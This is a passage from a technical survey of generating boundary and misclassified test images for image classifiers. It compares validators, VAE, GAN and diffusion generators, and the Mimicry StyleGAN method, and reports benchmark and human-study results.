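Small pixel changes avoid most of this trouble, but the resulting images stay close to the seed. Riccio and Tonella suggest combining the two approaches. A latent search would create new images, a validator would remove the invalid ones, and a tool like DLFuzz would then make small pixel changes to the rest. This should give more varied seeds with more reliable labels, but any failures would still reveal problems with robustness rather than generalisation.

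### Newer validators and vision-language models

More recent validators learn from people's judgements. In *DeepNaqqal*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained a new final part to predict whether people would find an image valid. They used the human-rated digit images from the five-generator study and enlarged its ImageNet set to 480 images, also rated by people. They kept 30% of the images for testing.

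They also tested three vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Each model received an image and a description of what counts as valid, and had to answer whether the image fit the description. DeepSVDD, another older method, rejects an image if its features lie too far from a central point for the training data. The table shows how often each validator agreed with people.

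| Validator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
| DAIV | 67.7% | 70.1% | 94.7% |
| SelfOracle | 83.4% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
| DeepSVDD | 82.6% | 79.2% | 68.4% |
| LLaVA | 66.7% | 61.0% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o | 77.7% | 68.2% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2% | 75.2% | 92.2% |

DeepNaqqal is clearly the best of these. On the digit sets, it is also the only one that beats accepting every image, which would score about 96% on MNIST and 81% on SVHN. This advantage depends on training it with images from the same generators. When Maryam and colleagues trained it on four generators and tested it on the fifth, its average fell to 96.0% on MNIST and 81.9% on SVHN, almost exactly the scores for accepting every image. It still helped with tools that produce many invalid images. For DeepJanus's house numbers, it matched human judgments in 73.7% of cases, compared with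 61% for accepting every image.

The vision-language models never beat the best older validator. Surprisingly, GPT-5.1 rejected about three quarters of DLFuzz's handwritten digits, all of which people had found valid. Adding labelled examples to the instructions made the models worse, because they tended to repeat the labels in the examples. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, and newer models may do better, but these results are a good reason to compare any such model's judgments with people's before relying on it.

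It also helps to test the judge on real photographs. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, with three vision-language models that judged artificial fog, rain, snow and darkness in driving scenes. The models rejected some real bad-weather photographs too, so Ruck and colleagues used the acceptance rate for real images as the standard for artificial ones. They have not yet compared the models' verdicts with people's. Irrelevant material can also affect such judges. In *It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026), thirteen models had to label sentences and ignore an accompanying picture, but adding the picture changed about a fifth of their labels.

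Even a perfect validity check would not solve the dilemma at the boundary. The house number that SINVAD turned into a clear 1 is a valid image, and DeepNaqqal should accept it. A check can detect that the digit changed only by comparing the image with its seed.

Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, present HiL-TV, a tool for checking whether altered images are valid. It calculates 13 measures of how much an image differs from its original, including an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and a small classifier trained on human labels predicts which combinations are acceptable. When the classifier's confidence is low, a person labels the image, and the tool retrains the classifier with that label. One of the paper's two data sets contains photographs of power-line equipment with artificial snow, rain or fog. Experts checked that a cracked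 insulator, for instance, was still cracked in the altered picture. The other contains altered CIFAR-10 photographs. An altered photograph counts as valid if people asked whether it shows a car give the same answer as for the original.

With equal amounts of human labelling, HiL-TV averaged 97% accuracy and clearly outperformed a check based on the autoencoder alone. But to get 96% of the verdicts right, people had to label 19.5% of the power-line images and 48.8% of the CIFAR-10 images, and to get 99% right, they had to label 43% and 82.1%. These images had undergone ordinary changes in weather, brightness or compression. Images from a boundary search would probably need even more human labelling, because the search favours changes that make the class uncertain.

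## Autoencoders, adversarial networks and diffusion models compared as test generators

In the five-generator study, each tool had its own search as well as its own way of making images, so a poor result could come from either. In their 2024 benchmark, Maryam and colleagues changed only the image generator, combining the same genetic algorithm with a variational autoencoder, a generative adversarial network and a diffusion model. They used each combination to test classifiers on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet classes, teddy bear and pizza.

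### Adversarial networks and diffusion models

A generative adversarial network trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a random latent vector into a picture, and the discriminator classifies pictures as real or generated. Training adjusts the generator to make its pictures harder to detect. Blurred pictures are easy to detect, so the generator learns to avoid the blur that an autoencoder's squared pixel error encourages. However, the training is less stable, and the generator may learn to produce only a few kinds of picture. The basic design also has no encoder, so a search starts from a random vector instead of a real photograph. In the benchmark, the generator also takes the desired class as input. For ImageNet, this generator is BigGAN, which Feature Perturbations also used.

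A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes each picture with random noise, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, write as

$$x_t=a_tx_0+b_t\epsilon$$

where x<sub>0</sub> is the original picture and ε is the noise. As t increases, a<sub>t</sub> shrinks and b<sub>t</sub> grows until hardly anything but noise remains. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, the noise is −1, a<sub>t</sub> is 0.8 and b<sub>t</sub> is 0.6. The noisy pixel is then 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. A network that predicts the noise correctly lets the program recover the original value, (−0.2 + 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. A single prediction from very noisy input gives a poor picture, so the program removes the noise in many small steps. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise.

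The benchmark uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, which removes noise from a compressed version of the picture and then decodes the result into pixels. The genetic algorithm changes the starting noise, a latent vector of 16,384 random numbers. Any change passes through every denoising step before it becomes visible.

A text prompt tells Stable Diffusion what to draw. At each step, the network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the guidance scale ω sets how strongly the prompt counts. The formula that Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, give for this can be rearranged as

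$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{without}}+\omega\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}}-\epsilon_{\text{without}})$$

If the model predicts 0.2 for one latent number without the prompt and 0.5 with it, a scale of 1 gives 0.5, a scale of 1.4 gives 0.62 and a scale of 3.5 gives 1.25. Higher scales make the picture follow the prompt more closely but reduce variety. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) used a scale of 7.5 with the same model.

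Maryam and colleagues used a guidance scale of 3.5 to create the seeds and 1.4 during the search. The lower scale allows more variation, but it also weakens the prompt's control over the class while the search pushes the image towards another class. Because the same latent vector produces a different image at each scale, part of the difference between a seed and its result may come from the change of scale rather than the search.

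### One search for all three generators

The search begins with 100 seeds per generator and discards any that the classifier gets wrong. For each remaining seed, it creates 25 slightly altered latent vectors and then repeats the following steps for up to 250 rounds:

1. The generator turns all 25 vectors into images, and the classifier evaluates them.
2. The algorithm calculates each image's confidence margin. If any margin is negative, it returns the image with the lowest one and stops.
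3. Otherwise, it keeps the ten vectors with the lowest margins.
4. It creates 15 new vectors by crossover, each from two of those ten, with the cut at a random point.
5. It mutates each new vector with random numbers from a bell curve, multiplied by a step size δ.
6. It clamps the result, which means that it cuts any number outside the range seen in training back to the nearest limit.

For example, cutting (1.2, −0.4, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.3, −1.1, 0.6) in the middle and joining the first half of one to the second half of the other can give (1.2, −0.4, −1.1, 0.6). If the permitted range is −4 to 4 and a mutation produces 4.02, clamping changes it to 4.

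The small step starts at one ten-thousandth of the range of latent values and the large step at one thousandth, so a range of 8 gives steps of 0.0008 and 0.008. The ten best vectors survive each round, so the best margin should not get worse. The algorithm doubles the step when the best margin stays the same and resets it to its starting value when the margin improves. The table shows an invented search from a pizza seed with a margin of 0.76.

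| Round | Step used | Lowest margin | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.74 | The step stays at 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.74 | The step doubles |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.74 | The step doubles again |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.41 | The step returns to 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.12 | The step stays at 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.008 | −0.05 | The search stops |

The classifier might give the final image a confidence of 0.43 for pizza and 0.48 for trifle, a layered dessert. In *GIFTbench*, the 2026 release of the benchmark as a tool, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues show four actual images that were generated as pizzas but that an ImageNet classifier labelled as trifles. They suggest that a trifle's cream and red berries resemble the toppings of a pizza seen from above.

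An image with a margin of −0.05 is a boundary input, but the algorithm does not guarantee a margin that close to zero. After a long stall, the step may have grown so much that the margin drops from 0.3 to −0.6 in one round. If several images cross the boundary in the same round, the algorithm returns the one with the most negative margin, which is usually the worst choice for a tester who wants a near-tie.

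The search also does not guarantee a frontier pair. SINVAD penalises distance from the seed, but this fitness function ignores it, so the pizza's toppings, plate and background can all change on the way to the boundary. The last correctly classified images are not necessarily close to the result, because crossover can combine the halves of two quite different vectors. To get a pair, a tester would have to save the vector for one of those images and repeatedly halve the gap between it and the final vector, as with SINVAD.

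Maryam and colleagues found clamping essential for keeping images valid, but it limits each number separately. It would therefore allow a vector in which all 16,384 numbers are 3.9, although random sampling would practically never produce one.

### What the searches found

The searches produced 1,819 misclassified images. Two people from a group of 364 judged each image. The possible answers resembled those in the five-generator study, but for ImageNet they included the eight classes the classifier had predicted most often.

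The table gives the results for the large step. "Valid" is the share of misclassified images that both people considered valid, so an image on which they disagreed counts as invalid. The five-generator study left such images out, which makes its percentages higher and not directly comparable. "Label kept" is the share of valid images that were still in the seed's class, and "usable" is the number of images that met both conditions. The last column is a rough estimate of the drawing time for each seed, calculated by multiplying the average number of rounds by 25 images and the average time per image.

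| Task | Generator | Correct seeds out of 100 | Misclassified | Valid | Label kept | Usable | Drawing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Autoencoder | 99 | 100% | 74% | 49% | 36 | 0.4 s |
| MNIST | Adversarial network | 99 | 97% | 70% | 63% | 42 | 1.9 s |
| MNIST | Diffusion model | 87 | 100% | 40% | 34% | 12 | 11 min |
| SVHN | Autoencoder | 66 | 100% | 39% | 31% | 8 | 2.7 s |
| SVHN | Adversarial network | 84 | 99% | 36% | 50% | 15 | 1.7 s |
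| SVHN | Diffusion model | 95 | 100% | 23% | 18% | 4 | 7 min |
| CIFAR-10 | Autoencoder | 39 | 100% | 31% | 33% | 4 | 1.2 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial network | 69 | 100% | 32% | 23% | 5 | 1.1 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion model | 87 | 100% | 62% | 69% | 37 | 11 min |
| Teddy bear | Autoencoder | 14 | 100% | 100% | 64% | 9 | 0.4 s |
| Teddy bear | Adversarial network | 85 | 100% | 84% | 32% | 23 | 14 s |
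| Teddy bear | Diffusion model | 87 | 100% | 94% | 56% | 46 | 5 min |
| Pizza | Autoencoder | 25 | 100% | 80% | 75% | 15 | 0.8 s |
| Pizza | Adversarial network | 99 | 100% | 87% | 51% | 44 | 25 s |
| Pizza | Diffusion model | 73 | 100% | 100% | 86% | 63 | 10 min |

With the large step, nearly every search ended in a misclassification, so the misclassification rate doesn't distinguish the generators. The rates differ more with the small step. The next table shows the share of correct seeds that led to a misclassification, with the number of usable images in brackets.

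| Task | Autoencoder | Adversarial network | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4% (2) | 8% (5) | 51% (6) |
| SVHN | 50% (7) | 43% (5) | 69% (15) |
| CIFAR-10 | 82% (5) | 67% (4) | 90% (29) |
| Teddy bear | 100% (9) | 100% (23) | 99% (39) |
| Pizza | 100% (21) | 88% (36) | 97% (65) |

Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps harm validity or label preservation. This holds for most of the tasks, but not for the diffusion model on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. There, the large step raised misclassifications from 66 to 95 but cut the usable images from 15 to 4, so a tester who counted only misclassifications would have preferred the worse setting.

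### Digits and photographs

For handwritten digits, the two simpler generators are clearly the better choice. With the large step, they produced three to three and a half times as many usable images as the diffusion model, and generated them in seconds. Maryam and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion was harder to adapt to small grey digits because it was trained on colour pictures.

On SVHN, the result is less clear. The adversarial network with the large step and the diffusion model with the small step each gave 15 usable images, the most of any generator. Simple generators are sufficient here only in the sense that the diffusion model, which needs more computation, did no better than the best of them.

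On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model produced 37 usable images, the adversarial network 5 and the autoencoder 4. The diffusion model's count is about seven times the adversarial network's. Maryam and colleagues describe it as up to 32 times as many, but 32 is the difference between the two counts.

The diffusion model also gave the most usable images for both ImageNet classes, but it beat the autoencoder largely because the classifier recognised more of its seed images. For teddy bears, the classifier recognised only 14 of the autoencoder's 100 seeds, which were of lower quality, compared with 87 of the diffusion model's. The search produced 9 usable images from those 14 seeds, a slightly better rate than the diffusion model's 46 out of 87. For pizza, the diffusion model had both more recognised seeds and a higher rate of usable images.

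The autoencoder also needed the fewest rounds on ImageNet, averaging 1.4 for teddy bears with the large step. Maryam and colleagues attribute this to its smooth latent space. A simpler explanation is that the classifier was barely confident about the blurred seeds, so almost any change was enough to alter its prediction. The benchmark does not report the seeds' starting margins, which would help decide between the two explanations.

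Higher-quality photographic images take much longer to generate. The diffusion model took 1.9 seconds per ImageNet image, while BigGAN took 0.02 seconds. But training BigGAN took 15 days, whereas adapting Stable Diffusion to the two ImageNet classes took half an hour because others had already done most of its training.

### What else differed besides the generator

These results are not a clean comparison of the three designs, mainly because Stable Diffusion had already been trained on other images. Maryam and colleagues trained the autoencoders and adversarial networks on the same images as the classifiers. They used a pretrained Stable Diffusion model and fine-tuned it for five epochs with low-rank adaptation, which freezes the existing weights and trains small additional matrices. The model had therefore already learned to generate pizzas and teddy bears from a much larger collection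 of captioned pictures. For ImageNet, they also fine-tuned it separately on each class, whereas BigGAN covered all 1,000 classes.

The diffusion model and the adversarial network both receive the intended class throughout the search, the first through its prompt and the second through a class input. The autoencoder has no such input, so once a mutation has moved its latent vector away from the encoded seed, nothing steers the image back towards the seed's class. This may partly explain why the autoencoder preserved labels less often than the diffusion model on CIFAR-10. Adding a class input to the autoencoder, as Byun and Rayadurgam did for their digits, would make the comparison fairer.

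The generators also started from different seeds. The autoencoder encoded real test images, while the other two used random vectors. Seeds that the classifier got wrong were then removed, so each generator continued with a different set, and some sets may have been easier to push across the boundary than others. The step sizes were equal fractions of each generator's latent range, but equal fractions do not necessarily cause equally visible changes. On MNIST, the small step was enough for half of the diffusion model's seeds but only 4% of the autoencoder's. The lower guidance scale during the search may account for some of that gap.

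Many of these differences do not matter to a tester, who can also download a pretrained model. The benchmark shows that this works well for pizza, but it covers only two of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, both of them familiar. That is limited evidence of how well a pretrained model would work for a class that is rare in captioned pictures, such as a particular machine part.

### Diffusion models steered by the classifier

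The benchmark's search evaluates finished images and never uses the classifier's gradient. Several later methods use this gradient to steer the diffusion model itself, and the best documented one intended for testing is HyNeA. Weissl and colleagues attach a second network to the diffusion model. It is a copy of some of the model's own layers, connected through weights that start at zero, so at first it has no effect on the picture. For each test, HyNeA generates an image and trains only the attached network to minimise

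$$\mathcal{L}=d(X,X_0)-\ln p_{\text{target}}(X)$$

Here d is the pixel distance between the current image X and the first image X<sub>0</sub>, and p<sub>target</sub> is the classifier's confidence in a chosen wrong class. The last term falls from 3.0 to 0.7 as that confidence rises from 0.05 to 0.5. The distance term favours images that differ little from X<sub>0</sub>, which the benchmark's fitness function does not do. HyNeA stops once the prediction has changed, so it too tends to end near the boundary, although it doesn't search for an exact tie.

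Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with the benchmark's diffusion generator on three ImageNet classifiers. Both produced a misclassification every time. HyNeA needed an average of 17 to 25 classifier evaluations and 64 to 98 seconds per test, compared with 282 to 700 evaluations and 190 to 213 seconds for the benchmark's generator. HyNeA's results also resembled their starting images more closely. All of HyNeA's results reached the intended class, while 75% to 84% of the other generator's results fell outside the two classes the classifier had originally ranked highest, as expected from an untargeted search.

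People judged that 79% of HyNeA's images kept their label, compared with 46% for the benchmark's generator. HyNeA's figure is based on 20 images. The 46% figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four images, each rated by about ten people. In the benchmark itself, 53% of the misclassified teddy bears and 86% of the misclassified pizzas from the large-step search were usable. HyNeA needs access to the classifier's weights, but the genetic algorithm does not.

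Collins and colleagues warn that using the gradient, even with a diffusion model, can produce an ordinary-looking picture with an almost invisible disturbance, which is the kind of failure DLFuzz already finds. To get visible changes, their tool NatADiff averages the gradient over several transformed copies of the image, such as rotated and cropped ones, so that disturbances that work only at exact pixel positions tend to cancel out. It also adds a second prompt that names both classes, for example "banana and burger", with a weight of one fifth.

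NatADiff fooled the classifier that guided it in 97% to nearly 100% of cases and took about 103 seconds per image. With ResNet-50 as the guide and the most similar class as the target, eight other classifiers misclassified 45% to 72% of the images. Collins and colleagues interpret this as a weakness that the networks share. But a prompt for a banana and a burger can produce a picture containing both, in which case "banana" is not really a mistake. The misclassification rate alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so people would have to look at the pictures.

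Wei and colleagues come closest to generating boundary inputs in the strict sense. They trained a small diffusion model on MNIST alone and corrected every denoising step with a classifier's gradient. In one version, the target is a confidence of 0.5 for each of two digits. The loss is the cross-entropy

$$-0.5\ln p_3-0.5\ln p_7$$

for an image between 3 and 7. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 1.20, and an exact tie gives the minimum, 0.69. They kept an image only if both confidences exceeded 0.4, so the gap between them could not be more than 0.2. In another version, two classifiers must confidently give different answers, much as in DeepXplore. To remove shapes that were not digits, they also trained a network on the answers of 276 people who had been asked exactly that.

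They then asked 246 other people to name the digit in 19,943 of these images, generated with both versions. People disagreed to some extent on more than half of them. The answers usually favoured one or both of the intended digits, but some pairs produced an even split much more often than others. More than 35% of the images for 4 and 9 divided people between the two digits, compared with less than 3% for 1 and 8. The images were made to produce disagreement, for research on perception. For a tester, the result means that many images near a digit classifier's boundary have no single right answer, even after a validity check.

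But people's uncertainty differed from the classifier's. For one classifier, the correlation between the two across these images was only 0.08, probably in part because Wei and colleagues had selected images with similar confidences. The correlation rose to 0.74 after they retrained the classifier on people's answers. The retrained classifier's uncertainty could help identify images whose labels need rechecking.

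Other tools use diffusion models without searching for a near-tie. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) starts from real photographs that a network handles correctly and edits one property at a time, such as the colour of the car ahead. The network under test must not accelerate when a car is close in front, and changing that car to blue, green or teal repeatedly made it break this rule. The original and edited photographs can form a frontier pair that also shows an engineer which property mattered. This approach partly brings back the input model, because an expert has to write a tree of properties to vary, although the tool can add to the tree, as it did with teal.

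## Mimicry: mixing the features of two classes with StyleGAN

SINVAD and the benchmark's genetic algorithm both add random numbers to a latent vector, with no information about which changes lead towards another class. Mimicry (Weißl et al., 2025) directs the search towards the class that the classifier ranks second. It generates one image of that class and one of the seed's class, then mixes their latent vectors until the classifier assigns both classes nearly equal confidence. Because it needs no input model, it also works on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, unlike DeepJanus.

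The mixing depends on StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network whose latent vector has a separate part for each layer of the generator.

### A latent vector in layers

A conventional adversarial network turns its random vector z directly into a picture. StyleGAN first passes z and the class the picture should show through a second, smaller network, the mapping network, which outputs an intermediate latent vector, w. The synthesis network then generates the picture, starting with a coarse version and adding detail layer by layer, and each layer receives its own part of w.

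The part that enters an early layer therefore controls larger features than the part that enters a late layer. In StyleGAN2, the version that Mimicry uses for most data sets, the first three layers mainly set the overall shape and perspective, the next four set textures and finer structure, and the last ones mostly affect colour. Other versions have a different number of layers but the same general arrangement.

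Because the parts are separate, a program can take some from one image and the rest from another. Weißl and colleagues illustrate this with a blue car and a white truck from CIFAR-10. Giving the car the truck's late layers should mostly change its color, while using the truck's early layers should change its shape. SINVAD represents an image as a single vector, so a program can't choose between changing color and changing shape in this way.

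StyleGAN learns this separation without labels, by scale rather than by meaning. When it generates a picture of a dog, the early layers control pose, size and viewpoint together. A tester can change the dog's shape and keep its colours, but no layer turns only its head. The latent space is therefore less entangled than SINVAD's, but its features are still much harder to change separately than the control points of a road.

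### From a seed to a near-tie

Suppose a tester wants boundary inputs for the digit 5. Mimicry proceeds as follows:

1. It samples a random vector and has StyleGAN generate a 5. If the classifier gives any other answer, it discards the image and samples again.
2. It looks up which class has the second-highest confidence for this seed, say 6, and makes that class the target.
3. It samples another latent vector, this time for the class 6.
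4. It creates a population of random weight lists, each with one weight between 0 and 1 for every layer.
5. For each list, it mixes the two latent vectors, generates the resulting image and runs the classifier on it.
6. It scores the lists on two objectives, keeps the best ones, breeds new lists from them and returns to step 5 until it has used up its budget.

The mixing in step 5 is linear interpolation, carried out separately for each layer:

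$$w'=\kappa\,w_0+(1-\kappa)\,w_g$$

Here w<sub>0</sub> is the seed's vector, w<sub>g</sub> is the target's, and κ is the list of weights. A weight of 1 keeps the seed's layer, and 0 replaces it with the target's. Suppose a simplified generator has three layers, which control shape, texture and colour, with one number in each. If the seed is (1.0, 0.4, −0.6), the target is (−1.0, 0.8, 0.2) and the weights are (0.9, 0.5, 1.0), the mixed vector is (0.8, 0.6, −0.6). Its shape comes almost entirely from the seed, its texture is halfway between the two, and its colour is the same as the seed's.

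Mimicry searches with AGE-MOEA-2, an existing evolutionary algorithm for problems with one or more goals. Mimicry needs the classifier's confidences but not its weights. It also needs a StyleGAN that accepts a class as input and was trained on the same kind of data as the classifier.

Discarding misclassified seeds in step 1 makes sense for a boundary search, because those images are already past the boundary. They may still be useful to a tester, since Byun and Rayadurgam collected such images and about two thirds were real faults.

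Interpolation also limits how far the search can go. Every number in the mixed vector lies between the corresponding numbers of two vectors that StyleGAN produced, so Mimicry can't drift towards extreme values and doesn't need the benchmark's clamping. But mixing two good pictures may not produce a good one, because a shape halfway between a shark and a hen may be neither animal.

The search is also limited to one target vector. Mimicry can only change the proportions of the mixture, so if the sampled 6 has an odd slant or a very thick stroke, every mixture will take on some of that slant or thickness. Duan and colleagues have since compared Mimicry with their own generator, LATTE, which moves towards examples of other classes in single steps.

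### Choosing the target

Weißl and colleagues chose the second most likely class because the classifier's confidences contain information about its boundaries. If the classifier gives a seed 0.90 for 5, 0.05 for 6 and almost nothing for 1, the boundary with 6 is probably easier to reach than the one with 1. They compare this with ordinary boundary testing, where a tester tries values around a known limit instead of sampling everywhere. Some boundaries are also more meaningful than others, since a 7 can turn gradually into a 1 but hardly into an 8.

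The ranking is less reliable when the classifier is almost certain. If a seed gets a confidence of 0.9998 for class 5, the runner-up may get 0.0001 and the next class 0.00008. Such a small difference is weak evidence of which border is closer.

Mimicry's target class can change during the search. If mixing a 5 with a 6 raises the classifier's confidence in 3, the search may settle on the border between 5 and 3. Weißl and colleagues call this a dynamic target and expect it to help the search escape dead ends. A tester who specifically needs the border between 5 and 6 would have to keep the target class fixed.

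### Balance and novelty

The first objective, the dynamic confidence balance, measures how far the classifier is from a tie. With a single rival class, which is how Weißl and colleagues use it, the formula becomes

$$\omega_{dcb}=\frac{|\hat y_1-\hat y_2|}{\hat y_1+\hat y_2}$$

where ŷ<sub>1</sub> is the confidence in the seed's class and ŷ<sub>2</sub> is the confidence in its rival. Confidences of 0.90 and 0.05 give 0.85/0.95, or 0.89. Confidences of 0.55 and 0.43 give 0.12/0.98, or 0.12. An exact tie gives 0.

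The value therefore falls as the confidences become more equal, so the search has to minimise it. The paper incorrectly states that the balance is higher when the confidences are more similar. The formula must be the intended version, since the second objective is also written for minimisation and maximising this one would move the search away from the boundary.

The formula gives the same score whichever confidence is larger. An image with 0.43 for 5 and 0.55 for 6 also scores 0.12, although the classifier now gets it wrong. A Mimicry result may thus lie on either side of the boundary, and Weißl and colleagues accept both. The benchmark's search returns only images that the classifier gets wrong, but Mimicry's result count does not measure the number of failures.

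The second objective rewards novelty:

$$\omega_{d2}=1-\min\frac{d_2(a,p)}{\sqrt n}$$

Here p is a new weight list, a is a list from the parent population, d<sub>2</sub> is the Euclidean distance between them and n is the number of weights in each list. The minimum is the distance from p to the closest parent list. If the closest list is (1.0, 0.6, 0.2, 0.0) and the new list is (0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4), they are 0.6 apart. Dividing by √4 gives 0.3, so the objective is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A more distant list would score lower, which is better.

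DeepJanus also rewards novelty, but it compares each pair of inputs with a lasting archive of results, while Mimicry compares weights, and only with the previous generation. Two quite different sets of weights can produce nearly the same image. For example, if the seed and the target have similar colours, changing the late-layer weights has almost no visible effect.

The novelty objective also pushes the weights towards zero and one, because it rewards distance between lists and the lists that differ most from each other consist of those two values. Weißl and colleagues observed this in all five data sets. When they removed the objective for CIFAR-10, the weights spread out more evenly. With the objective, Mimicry behaves much like the older technique of swapping whole layers and loses some of the fine control that interpolation was supposed to add.

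### Five data sets and one budget

Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with SINVAD on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and with DeepJanus on the first three. The system under test was always a WideResNet-50-2, a large standard image classifier. It was 81.6% accurate on ImageNet, 81% on CIFAR-10 and more than 90% on the others.

They trained a StyleGAN2 for each of the two greyscale data sets and for SVHN. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used existing generators. The ImageNet generator was StyleGAN-XL, a much larger version. Their ImageNet pictures measured 128 by 128 pixels and came from only the first ten of the 1,000 classes. Seven of these are fish, including three sharks and two rays, and the other three are cock, hen and ostrich.

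Each tool had to find ten boundary inputs for each of ten classes, or 100 per data set, and could run the classifier up to 15,000 times for each. SINVAD and DeepJanus started from randomly chosen real images, while Mimicry generated its own seeds.

The main measure was boundary distance, the Euclidean distance between the classifier's confidences and a perfect tie (0.5 for each of two classes and 0 for the rest). The table shows this distance and the value of Mimicry's first objective for four invented results.

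| Confidences | Confidence balance | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 0.55, 0.43, 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 for each of five classes | 0 | 0.55 |

The last row shows a gap in the objective, since a five-way tie is perfectly balanced but far from a two-class boundary. The image is probably also poor, because a classifier often spreads its confidence this way when an image shows nothing clearly. Higher combined confidence improves the objective only while the two leading classes are unequal.

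### How close each tool came

Mimicry's images were closer to the boundary than those of the other tools in all eight comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. The exception was the comparison with SINVAD on MNIST's handwritten digits, where SINVAD's much simpler autoencoder did about as well (p = 0.283). In the abstract of the journal version, Weißl and colleagues report that Mimicry came up to 25 times closer than the other tools.

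DeepJanus's distances are larger partly because it searches for frontier pairs, whose members need not be near a tie. A boundary distance of 0.5 would not make such a pair less useful as a frontier pair.

A second measure, the escape ratio, is the share of results for which the seed's class is no longer one of the classifier's top two. For example, a search that starts from a 5 and ends with a tie between 3 and 8 has found a boundary, but not a boundary of class 5. The table also gives the mean running time for 15,000 iterations.

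| Data set | Escape ratio: Mimicry | SINVAD | DeepJanus | Seconds: Mimicry | SINVAD | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 79 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 77 | 3.4 | 7.9 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 78 | 3.5 | 105 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.30 | – | 81 | 4.9 | – |
| ImageNet | 0.07 | 0.59 | – | 413 | 7.8 | – |

On ImageNet, 59 of SINVAD's 100 results had lost their connection with the seed's class, compared with seven of Mimicry's. This gives Mimicry a clear practical advantage for a tester who wants to examine one class. The difference follows fairly directly from the objectives. Mimicry's balance formula contains the confidence in the seed's class, so that confidence has to stay high. SINVAD accepts any image that changes the classifier's answer, whether or not the old class stays in second place.

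However, the escape ratio does not measure whether Mimicry reached its original target. A search aimed at the border between 5 and 6 that ends at the border between 5 and 3 counts as a success. The figures therefore show that Mimicry keeps to the seed's class, but not that it controls which class is on the other side of the boundary.

SINVAD's failure on photographs may be due as much to its settings as to its entangled latent space. SINVAD reduces its mutation size when the search makes no progress, and stops once the mutations become too small. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it stopped at the earliest possible point, having used only a small part of its 15,000 predictions. Kang and colleagues had earlier used SINVAD to generate images very close to the boundary on shrunken ImageNet photographs. A comparison with the early stop disabled would help to separate the two causes.

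Mimicry is much slower than SINVAD, taking about 53 times as long on ImageNet and 16 to 24 times as long on the other data sets. Each ImageNet result takes nearly seven minutes, so 100 results take about eleven and a half hours. Mimicry's times are predictable, though, whereas DeepJanus's time for SVHN had a mean of 105 seconds and a standard deviation of 258. DeepJanus's mutations depend on certain patterns in the traced outline, and when a house number lacks them, the mutations have no effect and the search takes longer.

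### Coverage and blur

Weißl and colleagues also measured label coverage, which is high when the results are spread evenly over all possible rival classes. They conclude that Mimicry significantly outperforms the other tools on this measure too, but their tests support that in only three of eight comparisons: against DeepJanus on SVHN, and against SINVAD on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Their one-sided test tested only whether Mimicry's coverage was higher, so a p-value close to 1 suggests that the other tool's coverage was higher. Mimicry's coverage was evidently lower than SINVAD's on MNIST (p = 0.986) and Fashion-MNIST (p = 0.998), and lower than DeepJanus's on MNIST (p = 0.998).

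Lower label coverage isn't necessarily a weakness, because a search that follows the most plausible confusions will visit fewer classes. Weißl and colleagues also argue that very high coverage can indicate poor control. If so, label coverage is a doubtful measure of success for a targeted tool, including on the data sets where Mimicry scored higher.

The last automatic measure detects blurring. It subtracts the seed from the result, applies a filter that responds to edges and calculates the variance of the filtered picture. If a search has only smeared the image, the difference contains few sharp edges and the variance is low. Mimicry scored significantly higher than SINVAD on every data set except Fashion-MNIST, with the largest differences on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This fits the example pictures, in which SINVAD blurs the photographs while Mimicry changes their structure.

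DeepJanus scored highest, but mostly because its black-and-white drawings have hard edges. Random specks would also score well. A high score can support the claim that an image is not merely blurred, but a person still has to decide whether the new structure makes sense.

### What people recognised

For each data set, Weißl and colleagues recruited 30 people online and kept the answers of about 20 who passed an attention check. Every participant saw ten images from each tool and selected all the classes they recognised, or answered that none applied.

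In the table, label preservation is the share of judgments that named the seed's class, and target preservation is the share that named the class on the other side of the boundary. Boundary preservation is the sum of the two. Validity is the share of judgments that named any class. All figures are percentages.

| Data set | Tool | Label preservation | Target preservation | Boundary preservation | Validity |
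|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mimicry | 46.0 | 42.2 | 88.2 | 96.5 |
| MNIST | SINVAD | 36.0 | 26.8 | 62.8 | 79.0 |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 69.0 | 9.0 | 78.0 | 83.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Mimicry | 41.7 | 28.0 | 69.7 | 94.4 |
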